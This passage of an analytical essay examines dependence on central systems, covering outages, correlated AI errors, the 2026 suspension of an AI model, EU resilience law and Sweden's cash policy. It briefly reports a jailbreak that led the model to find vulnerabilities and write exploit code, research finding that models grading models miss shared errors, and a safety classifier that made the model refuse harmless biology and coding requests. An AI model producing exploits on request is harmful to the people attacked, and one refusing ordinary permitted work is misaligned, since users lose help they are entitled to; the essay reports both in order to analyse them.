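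CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that crashed every time they started couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete a file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its 48-digit recovery key, which some companies had stored on servers that had also crashed. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the computers running the program were back online.

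Spreading the machines out did not prevent this failure, and it slowed the repair because someone had to reach each computer. Distance would have helped in Daejeon, where the danger was fire, but it doesn't protect machines that all receive the same update. Nor does it protect against an order to cut off access, which has already happened to one AI model. Still, most of the dispersed machines were running again within days because their hardware and files were intact, whereas Daejeon took three months.

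Companies can also take the simple precaution of sending an update to a few computers first. CrowdStrike has since said that it does this with such updates and lets customers delay them. If one in a hundred machines receives a faulty update an hour before the rest, the company can stop it when only those machines have failed. Operators of AI models can do the same when they replace one version with another. This works only for faults that appear quickly. A computer that won't start is obvious within minutes, but a new model that slightly underestimates the severity of old people's symptoms could pass a test of several weeks.

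### Different companies, the same mistakes

A central AI model can also fail its users while it is running normally. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it misjudges will be misjudged wherever they apply. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that this can lower the overall quality of hiring even if the model is more accurate than the people it replaces.

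In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm ranks the applicants with either its own reviewers or an algorithm that both can use, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both firms use the algorithm, they make the same mistakes, whereas independent reviewers would make different ones.

An invented case shows how the trap works. There are three applicants, and all that matters is which firm, if any, hires the best one. Each firm's own reviewers put the best applicant first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.5% of the time. Errors follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of applicants it has in the wrong order. (Each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.5 for the reviewers and by 0.45 for the algorithm.)

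| Who ranks the applicants | First firm hires the best | Second firm hires the best | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own reviewers | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| First uses the algorithm, second its reviewers | 46.5% | 43.0% | 89.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.9% | 43.9% | 87.7% |

The first firm gains by switching to the algorithm, from 44.2% to 46.5%. The second firm then gains by switching too, from 43.0% to 43.9%. But once both have switched, both are slightly worse off than when they started. Because both use the same list, if the firm that chooses first overlooks the best applicant, the other is more likely to overlook that person too.

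The loss here is less than one percentage point, and both firms would gain from sharing an algorithm that put the best applicant first more than about 62% of the time. As with the hundred offices, a shared system can be good enough to make up for its shared failures. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved only that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee this.

Buying from different AI companies should help if their models make different mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But so did larger and more accurate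 models, even when different companies made them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. Models used to grade other models gave higher scores to those that resembled them. A clinic or court that uses a second model to check the first may therefore miss some errors. Both papers tested models that are now out of date, mostly on questions with a known answer, so their figures don't directly show how often today's models would misjudge the same patient.

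Two models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often, because better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong in 10% of cases and share half of their errors. Both fail in 5% of cases. If their successors are each wrong in only 2% of cases but share 80% of their errors, both fail in 1.6%. Patients are safer overall, but the second model is a poorer fallback, because it is now right in only a fifth of the cases the first gets wrong, down from half.

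### What neighbours can and can't do

When a central system fails, people's first help often comes from others nearby. In *Social, Not Physical, Infrastructure* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich compared 39 neighbourhoods of Tokyo after the 1923 earthquake to test whether those with stronger social ties recovered better. He measured ties by how many people voted and how often residents held political demonstrations, since both require people to act together, and he measured recovery by population growth. Social ties predicted recovery better than earthquake damage, population density, wealth or education did.

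In *The Physical and Social Determinants of Mortality in the 3.11 Tsunami* (2015), Aldrich and Yasuyuki Sawada studied deaths from the 2011 Japanese tsunami across 133 towns, cities and villages, where the share of residents who died ranged from zero to about 10%. The height of the wave mattered greatly, but places with stronger social ties lost fewer people even after the researchers allowed for wave height and other differences. A plausible reason is that neighbours warned one another and helped people who couldn't get to high ground alone.

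These studies compare places that differed in many ways before the disaster, so they can't prove that the ties caused the recovery. Their measures are also indirect. The tsunami study used a low crime rate as a sign of strong ties, but a town may have little crime because its residents are well off or elderly. Population growth isn't quite the same as recovery either, since newcomers can replace people who never managed to return.

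Strong ties can also shut people out. Aldrich found that after the 2004 tsunami, village councils in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu helped their members get aid and rebuild quickly, but made recovery harder for people outside them, including women, Dalits, migrants and Muslims. A public office, by contrast, has a duty to serve everybody, at least in law.

How much neighbours can help also depends on which function has failed. They can carry an elderly woman upstairs, share food or pass on news without a computer, but they can't recreate a land register or 858 terabytes of files. Aldrich's findings are therefore encouraging about how people cope during an outage, but provide little evidence about restoring the service.

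### Local systems that are worse protected

The usual reply to worries about central systems is that small organisations protect themselves badly. A town hall with two technicians can't monitor its network all night, fix every vulnerability promptly and keep backups in another city. A national centre can employ specialists to do all of this and spread the cost over hundreds of offices. If local systems fail more often and lose more data each time, replacing the central system with local ones would expose people to more harm, though that harm would be less visible.

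Systems outside national data centres also fail badly. The US state of Nevada needed 28 days to restore its systems after a cyberattack in 2025, according to the Nevada Governor's Office in *Nevada completes 28 day recovery from statewide cyber incident*. Fifty employees worked 4,212 hours of overtime, and the state committed another $1.3 million to outside specialists, though it still paid its staff on time. One case can't show that smaller systems fail more often than larger ones, and Nevada's systems were themselves central for the whole state.

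A central system can also recover with its data intact. On 19 December 2024, Russian hackers knocked out Ukraine's state registers. The justice ministry restored them in about a month, and the minister in charge said that no data had been lost (Ukrinform, *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*, 2025). Preparation mattered more than the degree of centralisation, since Ukraine recovered from a deliberate attempt to destroy its registers, while South Korea permanently lost G-Drive through contractors' carelessness.

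The reply is strong, but it depends on the central operator using its advantages, and the operator in Daejeon did not. The leader of the government task force set up after the fire said that public data centres had fallen short of private ones on safety measures such as keeping batteries away from servers, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 2030년까지 전 시스템 재해복구 구축* (2026). Central operators can afford better protection, but somebody has to check that they have bought it. Until somebody has tested it, the 0.2% figure in the hundred-offices calculation is an assumption.

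South Korea is now adding that protection. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* (2026) reports that, under a plan announced in October 2026, the 76 most important systems will run in two data centres at once so that operators can restore them within an hour. Operators will have between three hours and three weeks to restore less important systems. Kim Ji-na's *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄* (2026) says that the Daejeon centre will close by 2030 and that operators of the more important systems must practise switching to the backup every year.

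These measures address what went wrong in Daejeon, and the yearly drills should reveal backups that exist only in plans. But they don't prepare offices for losing both centres at once, for example to a faulty update. Preparing for that would take telephone numbers, paper forms and staff who know how to use them. The disease agency's hotline, for instance, would have worked with both centres down. Sweden's experience with cash gives some idea of what keeping such alternatives would cost.

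## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: when a central system is withdrawn

After the Daejeon fire, everyone involved wanted the systems running again. Access to a central system can also end because someone in authority decides to end it, and then technicians cannot restore it. This happened in June 2026 to Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, three days after it went on the market. Anthropic's other models kept working. The episode is therefore good evidence of how suddenly access can end, but it does little to show how much harm people suffer when they lose a system they have long depended on.

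### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to only a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way round those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

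The US government responded to the Amazon report with export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Its directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not explain the security concern in any detail. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

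The directive did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A company that knew its users' nationalities could have withdrawn the model more selectively, but it would have needed to collect proof of identity from hundreds of millions of people.

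In a blog post named after Anthropic's, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) recorded the end of access with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 last replied just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern Time. A minute later the script received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Service ended a little over four and a half hours after the government's letter.

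Reports disagree about how long the suspension lasted. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) announced a return on 18 June, then retracted it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, put the suspension at about three weeks. According to Anthropic, the government lifted the controls on 30 June and the company restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off. The government had already let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 from 26 June, while people who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services regained access shortly after 1 July.

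Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised the government early access to new models for testing, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, computing power for joint research and help with a common industry standard. CyberScoop, a news site, attributes the return to an agreement with the Commerce Department on new safeguards. Anthropic describes its promises as a mixture of existing work and its own proposals, so it is unclear which of them the government insisted on.

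### What users lost

The documented losses are small. Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and Anthropic pointed them to Opus 4.8, though nobody has published figures on how many switched to it or to a competitor. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might suffer interruptions if their software called Fable 5 automatically, for example because it always adopted the newest model. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) about businesses that had built the model into their core work without a fallback. Neither firm named a business that had lost money or work, and both sell advice on such risks. But companies seldom publicise losses of this kind, so some may have gone unreported.

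When customers regained access to Fable 5, it was also somewhat less useful than the version they had paid for. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some users complained that it now refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks. Anthropic conceded that the new classifier more often flagged harmless requests during routine programming, and these requests then went to Opus 4.8.

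People who have used a model for longer have more to lose when it is withdrawn, even if its owner gives notice. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes users who consider the newer models worse at writing or useless for security research. These few comments can't show how common such problems are, but they come from people who had worked with the model for months.

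A replacement can also cause trouble without an interruption. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists dozens of planned retirements. In most cases, software that calls the old model will stop working. Google, however, planned to redirect requests for two of its older models to newer ones automatically from 1 December 2026. That avoids an outage, but the answers may change. Suppose a clinic's triage service ranks 200 callers a day, and the new model gives 95% of them the same priority as the old one did. The other ten would get a different priority, and the clinic might not notice until one of them came to harm.

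### Cursor's reprieve

OpenAI gave much more warning when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, a popular tool for writing code with AI models. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end the contract on 12 November. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice allowed, 76 days. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Musk companies had broken such terms before.

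Cursor depended on OpenAI less than the announcement suggested. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models there by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this would have been an incomplete fallback, because several of the tool's most convenient features work only with model access that Cursor supplies.

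OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, and that the agreement strengthens the protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. The main loss to Cursor's users was probably a delay in getting newer models, since OpenAI had said in August that it would not supply any in the meantime.

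The notice period gave the two companies time to negotiate and developers time to try alternatives. Fable 5's users had no such time, and a better contract would not have given them any. Customers can negotiate for notice of a supplier's own decisions but not of a government's, because most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend its service to comply with regulations, as Mishcon de Reya notes.

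### Four levels of dependence

Fable 5's users and Cursor's depended on different things, and a fallback for one kind of dependence may be useless for another.

| Dependence on | What could end access | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A recall or a planned retirement | Another model from the same company |
| One company | A cancelled contract, a bankruptcy or a ban on its products | Another company's model |
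| One country's suppliers | An order from that country's government | A model from another country, or one on the user's own computers |
| AI as such | A ban on AI for the task, or a fault that all available models share | People who can still do the work |

The suspension of Fable 5 was a problem of the first kind, so Opus 4.8 was an adequate substitute for most purposes. Opus 4.8 would not have helped the Pentagon's contractors in February 2026, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says that the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use any Anthropic product. Mishcon de Reya reports that a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's directive unenforceable. Until that ruling, a contractor would have needed another company's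 model.

A second American company is a poor fallback for a European firm that fears the US government. Sobhan reports that in the same month as the Fable directive, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Suppose each of two American suppliers has a 2% chance per year of having to withdraw its model from foreigners. If these events were independent, a firm's chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk came from orders that apply to every American company, the chance would be about 1%, or 25 times as high. Politis, a Cypriot newspaper, reports that the EU's financial supervisors warned in their autumn 2026 risk update that dependence on technology suppliers outside Europe could make geopolitical crises more damaging.

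Staff who can do the work themselves protect an organisation at every level in the table, but they are the most expensive fallback to maintain. Apart from testing, a second model costs little until it is needed, so organisations may be tempted to prepare only for the loss of a model or a supplier. A clinic with contracts for three AI triage services and no nurse who can triage is well prepared for a repeat of June 2026, but it couldn't triage patients if a regulator found that all three services underrate the same symptoms and stopped their use.

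### Running a model on one's own machines

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret. Other developers publish theirs, and nobody can switch off a copy of an open-weight model once a user has downloaded it. A copy downloaded in time therefore protects the user against the loss of a model, a company or a whole country's suppliers.

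Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. A company that lost every closed model in June would therefore have fallen back to roughly the standard of February, when most companies managed well. This weakens the usual objection that open-weight models aren't good enough. An average can hide larger gaps on particular tasks, though, and a hospital or bank would have to test an open-weight model on its own work before relying on it.

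Hardware is a bigger obstacle. At a common level of compression, each of a model's weights takes up half a byte of memory. A model with 27 billion weights needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. Willison (2026) wrote in November of running one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. But such models are usually weaker than the largest open ones. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion weights and would need about 500 gigabytes at the same compression. That takes at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus extra memory for the conversations. Serving hundreds of staff at once takes more hardware.

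Somebody also has to install the model, connect it to the organisation's records, protect it from intruders and check its answers after each change. An organisation that starts this work on the day its usual model disappears will be without AI for weeks. If it prepares earlier, it pays for equipment that may stand idle for years. Small organisations could share the cost by renting a common server, as long as its operator isn't subject to the government they are worried about. They would then depend on that operator, but if it let them down, they could move the same model elsewhere.

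### The case for being able to withdraw a model

There is also a strong safety argument for central control, because some models may turn out to be dangerous. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. If it had published the weights, anyone who had already downloaded them could have kept running the model despite the directive. An operator can also fix a model without withdrawing it. Anthropic's new classifier applied to every user from the day Fable 5 returned, whereas someone running a downloaded model can leave such a classifier out. Because Anthropic keeps customers' data on Fable 5 for 30 days, it can also investigate misuse that it could not see on private machines.

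It is doubtful that the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and Mishcon de Reya finds it hard to reconcile with the company's earlier descriptions of the model's dangerous abilities. Both can be true if, as Anthropic maintains, the jailbreak reached only abilities that other models also have, but outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own tests.

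Withdrawing a model helps most when no other available model has the same dangerous ability. If open-weight models trail by about four months, withdrawing a frontier model keeps its abilities from the public for about that long, unless other developers also withhold similar models. Defenders can use that time to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. A shorter lag makes open-weight models a better fallback, but it also reduces what a government gains by withdrawing a closed model.

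The power to withdraw a model can be used for good or bad reasons. Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argues that the directive of 12 June met none of these conditions. A law could allow immediate withdrawal for grave dangers and require a few weeks' notice for lesser ones, which would preserve most of the safety benefit and give users time to switch. Even a justified withdrawal becomes harder as dependence grows, because a government that can recall a three-day-old model may hesitate to recall one that hospitals have used for ten years.

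### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to plan for the loss of a technology supplier. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025, and it imposes this requirement in three main ways.

A firm must have an exit plan for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan has to identify alternatives and show how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business. The firm must also test the plan and review it periodically.

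Before signing such a contract, the firm has to assess concentration by asking whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier for other important functions. The assessment covers one firm at a time, so every bank could pass it while naming the same alternative supplier. If two suppliers shared a market 60 to 40 and the larger one withdrew, the smaller would have to handle two and a half times its usual load.

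DORA also addresses part of this problem by placing critical suppliers under direct European oversight. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities choose these suppliers from the registers of contracts that firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They consider how much damage a failure would do to the financial system, how important the firms that rely on the supplier are, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. They can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations.

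On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated the first 19 critical ICT suppliers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP, along with data-centre operators and specialists in financial technology. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models, but this may change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 considered direct oversight of AI developers likely. It would not be immediate, because a supplier has six weeks to object before its designation becomes final, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

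Oversight of the cloud companies did not protect access to Fable 5. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all on the European list in June 2026 and offered the model through their cloud services, but their customers lost access too. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud providers, even when the list includes their European subsidiaries. Designating Anthropic or OpenAI would give supervisors more information about how these companies work and might lead to better notice of planned changes, but it would not let supervisors order an American company to keep supplying a model that the US government had told it to withdraw.

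Exit plans are therefore the more useful part of DORA against a sudden withdrawal, but there is little public evidence that they work for AI. Firms have to test their plans but don't have to publish the results. The events of 2026 barely tested such plans, because Fable 5's users could move to a similar model from the same company and Cursor's users never had to move.

A bank that plans to replace one AI model with another would still depend on AI. DORA allows for bringing work back in-house, but this is realistic only if the bank still employs people who can do it. The European Banking Authority's September 2026 guidelines on services other than technology address this more directly. According to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*, they keep an older rule against firms becoming "empty shells", which have handed so much work to suppliers that little remains in-house. A bank could apply the same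 idea to AI by switching off its lending model for one day without warning and splitting applications equally between the alternative model and its loan officers. It would learn within hours whether each could cope.

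## Sweden's return to cash: what it takes to restore a fallback

Like a bank that has let its loan officers go, Sweden allowed its fallback, cash, to shrink before deciding that it needed one. Over fifteen years Swedes almost stopped using notes and coins, and banks and shops dismantled much of what cash needs to circulate. The state then tried to halt the decline and reverse parts of it. The case is good evidence of what it takes to keep an alternative that few people use on an ordinary day, and of who objects to paying for it. But AI played no part in it, and paying in cash takes so little skill that the case can't show how hard it is to recover a lost skill.

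### How cash became rare

In 2025, only 5% of Swedes had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop, down from 40% fifteen years earlier, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The government's bill on cash, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), gives a lower share for 2010, a quarter.

Such a decline reinforces itself. Suppose a shop has 5,000 customers a month and pays a company 1,000 kronor a month to collect its takings and bring it change. If 40% of customers pay in cash, each cash payment costs half a krona to handle, but if only 5% do, each costs four kronor and the shop has more reason to refuse cash. If it does refuse, its customers have less reason to carry any. In the Riksbank's 2025 survey of small businesses, a third did not accept cash, and about half of those had stopped within the previous five years.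 Their main reason was security, followed by the time cash takes and the difficulty of depositing it.

Banks also cut back their cash services. The number of places where people can take out cash fell by about 20% between 2020 and 2025, and the number of bank counters that accept shops' takings fell by about 85% between 2017 and 2024. Someone who isn't a customer of a particular bank can now pay a bill over the counter at only 32 places in the country. The fee is up to 200 kronor, and it falls on people who still depend on paying this way.

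Payments came to depend on a few shared systems. People used cards, including those stored on phones, for about 92% of their most recent purchases in shops. Denmark and Norway have national card networks, but Sweden relies on the American companies Visa and Mastercard. Swish, an app that moves money between bank accounts within seconds, belongs to Swedish banks and runs on the Riksbank's settlement system. In the 2025 survey, 91% of people had used it in the past month. Users confirm Swish payments with BankID, a privately run electronic identity that most Swedes also use to sign contracts and log in to public services.

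These systems rarely fail, which is one reason people trust them. But in spring 2025 attackers disrupted both BankID and Swish several times by flooding them with traffic. Of the small businesses surveyed, 86% said they could take payments without their usual internet connection, most often in cash or through Swish. Swish still needs a connection, so it may work over the mobile network when a shop's broadband fails, but it won't help if both are down.

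### Why the state stepped in

Officials first worried about access, because some elderly and disabled people can't use the digital services and some new arrivals can't get a bank account. Since January 2021, a law has required the six largest banks to provide places where people can withdraw cash and businesses can deposit it.

Cash Matters, a group that campaigns for cash, gives more weight to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which it says made politicians see that a society without cash was vulnerable. The 2021 law shows the change had begun earlier, but the war changed the argument. Swedish planners now assume the country must cope with a European war that seriously disrupts important services for at least three months. Finextra reports that the Riksbank's governor, Erik Thedéen, cited "the deteriorating security situation" when he urged companies to prepare for payments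 without the internet. The share of Swedes who dislike the decline of cash rose from 36% in 2022 to almost half in 2025, although seven in ten households still said they could manage without it.

Sweden's measures differ a good deal in how firmly they bind anyone.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals, and deposits by businesses | Law since January 2021 | At most 0.3% of people may live more than 25 km from a withdrawal point, and 1.22% from a deposit point |
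| Cash in food shops and pharmacies | Law from 1 July 2026 | Staffed checkouts, up to 5,920 kronor and 25 coins |
| Deposits by consumers, and change and deposit services for businesses | Law from 1 July 2026 | The largest banks |
| Card payments without a connection | Agreement of October 2025, due by 1 July 2026 | Food, medicine and fuel, for up to seven days |
| Cash at home | Advice from the Riksbank | About 1,000 kronor per adult |
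| Swish without a connection | Under study | Not yet decided |
| Cash for public services | Parliament has asked for an inquiry | Not yet decided |

The Riksbank also opened cash depots in Malmö and Sundsvall in 2025 and early 2026, and it now lets the two main cash-handling companies store its notes and coins on their own premises. Both steps put cash in more parts of the country and shorten delivery journeys.

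Cash is legal tender in Sweden, but businesses can usually choose which means of payment they accept, as the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains. The new law restricts this freedom only for food shops and pharmacies. The government inquiry behind it had also proposed letting people pay cash for health care, passports and driving licences, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025). The government left these out of the bill. When parliament adopted the bill, it asked the government to look at public services again, as the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* reports.

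The agreement on cards aims to keep card payments working in a reduced form when the connection fails. A card's chip can check the PIN without contacting the bank, and the shop's terminal can store the payment until the connection returns. Nobody can check the customer's balance until then, so someone has to accept the risk that the account is empty. The agreement covers only physical cards. In 2025, 18% of people had paid for their latest purchase with a card on their phone, and to pay offline they would need to carry the physical card and remember its PIN.

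Seven days is also much less than the three months in the defence plans. But a war might interrupt payments several times for a few days each, rather than once for months, and the agreement would then be more useful. The 1,000 kronor (around €93, according to RTÉ) is likewise meant to buy about a week's essentials. This precaution is cheap, since an adult who keeps that sum in a drawer gives up 20 kronor a year at an interest rate of 2%.

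### What shops, banks and lawyers objected to

Sweden's Council on Legislation, which examines draft laws, advised against the duty on shops, calling it unnecessary and ineffective. Food shops and pharmacies were already taking cash, no authority would check that they continued, and customers who were refused would have no claim against the shop. Statement's *How Cyber Threats Put Cash Back in Sweden’s Wallet* reports that these shops must "once again" accept cash, but hardly any had stopped. A 2024 trade survey found that 97% of grocers took it, and the inquiry found no pharmacy that refused. The opposition Social Democrats, who supported the bill, also thought that the duty on shops mainly set a norm.

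The government replied that the law was preventive. As fewer customers pay in cash, shops have less reason to accept it, and making them start again would probably cost more than asking them to continue, which is a good reason to act early. But the exemptions weaken the law. A shop may refuse cash if the cost of handling it would force the shop to close or if it can't keep its staff safe, and the shop itself decides whether either exemption applies. Since the cost per payment rises as cash use falls, more shops could claim the exemption just when cash is becoming scarce. Four opposition parties wanted some form of supervision. The majority considered it unnecessary for now, according to the finance committee's report on the bill, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*.

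Most of the resistance was about money. Pharmacies pointed out that they earn most of their income from subsidised prescriptions with fixed prices and margins, so they can't pass on the cost of handling cash. The bankers' association, Bankföreningen, wanted to keep the existing law and add voluntary commitments from the banks. It told the government that cash services have no viable business model and that the state should be responsible for the basic infrastructure. Loomis, the company that collects most shops' takings, agreed about the state's role. The finance committee complained that the law leaves a small part of the private sector with the main responsibility for keeping cash in use.

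Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, opposed the duty for different reasons. It argued that people who depend on cash would gain more from digital services they could use, and it wanted a fuller analysis of money laundering. Simpler apps might well help an elderly customer more than cash does on an ordinary day, but they would not help her during a network failure, which may be why the armed forces wanted every business to accept cash. The limit of 5,920 kronor partly addresses the concern about money laundering, because it covers a week's groceries but not a luxury watch.

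### A summer with too few cash machines

The older rules got an unplanned test in summer 2025. Bankomat, a company owned by the large banks, supplies most of Sweden's cash machines and had long relied on Loomis to fill them. It decided to run its own transport to depend less on one supplier and make deliveries more secure in the long term. The change went badly, and at times between May and September it left up to 30% of Bankomat's machines out of service. Some counties had only one or a few working machines.

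Even so, the banks met their legal target for withdrawals throughout. They could count ICA supermarkets as withdrawal points, and these made up about 41% of the total in December 2025. Most Swedes can't use these points, because ICA shops give cash only to customers of two banks, and then only if there is enough in the till. The authority that supervises the banks has also calculated that 838 cash machines in the three largest cities could disappear without breaking the rules, because the rules are based on distance and not on how many people a machine can serve. The Riksbank wants the government to stop banks from counting points that only some customers can use.

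The episode also showed how centralised the supply of cash is. A banknote works without electricity or a network, but Loomis was the only company collecting shops' takings commercially in 2024, and most businesses depend on it for coins. The cash already in people's wallets is a local fallback, but in a long crisis it would run out, and replacing it would depend on that centralised supply.

The Riksbank now asks people to spend cash regularly as well as keep some at home. About eight in ten Swedes say they do have cash at home, but if nobody spends it, shops have no reason to keep change and staff get no practice recognising genuine notes. Customers who pay in cash, like pilots who fly by hand, accept a little inconvenience to keep the alternative working. A real test of the new measures would be to cut the payment connection in one town for a day and see who could still buy food.

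### Norway's broader right

Norwegian law protects customers who want to pay in cash more strongly than Swedish law, which gives them no right of their own and provides for no fines. Since October 2024, consumers in Norway have been entitled to pay in cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner at most staffed premises where a business regularly sells goods or services, including cafés and hairdressers as well as grocers. Vending machines, unstaffed shops and places open only to a limited group are exempt. Norway's consumer authority can fine businesses that ignore the rule.

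Norwegians use cash even less than Swedes do, for about 2% of their latest shop purchases according to a 2024 report, though that figure is too early to measure the law's effect. Norway's rule should be better at keeping cash accepted everywhere, since a shop can't refuse it just because it decides the costs are too high. But the rule also makes many businesses maintain a till they rarely use. Sweden's narrower duty costs less and focuses on what people need in an emergency, but it depends on shops continuing to accept cash voluntarily.

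### The US Navy and the stars

The US Navy had to restore the skill of navigating by the sun and stars. A navigator can measure their height above the horizon with a sextant, note the exact time and use printed tables to work out a ship's position to within a mile or two. GPS gives the position continuously, to within a few metres. The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended most of its remaining training around 2006. The Navy resumed teaching ships' navigators in 2011 and Academy students in 2015, because it feared that an enemy could jam GPS or attack the computers on board.

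The Navy could do this quickly because others had kept the skill alive. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since international rules require merchant ship officers to learn it. Older naval officers remembered their training, and the US Naval Observatory had continued to publish the almanac of star positions. But officers who had joined during the gap had to learn the skill from scratch. Naval Academy students initially received only a few hours of lessons, too few to make them reliable navigators.

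Celestial navigation is also unusually easy to practise, because on any clear evening a navigator can take a sighting and compare the answer with GPS. A triage nurse who practises without AI can't check her judgement so easily, because the AI's answer may be wrong too. A profession that adopts AI everywhere at once may also have no group like the merchant marine that has its own reasons to keep teaching the old method.

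### When an exit is worth its price

Both countries and the Navy paid for something they hoped never to need. Economists have a way to judge when this is sensible. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* separately analysed irreversible choices. In Arrow and Fisher's example, developers who build on wild land now can't restore it if people later learn that it was worth more untouched, even though they could have built later if they had waited. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. It exists even for someone who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

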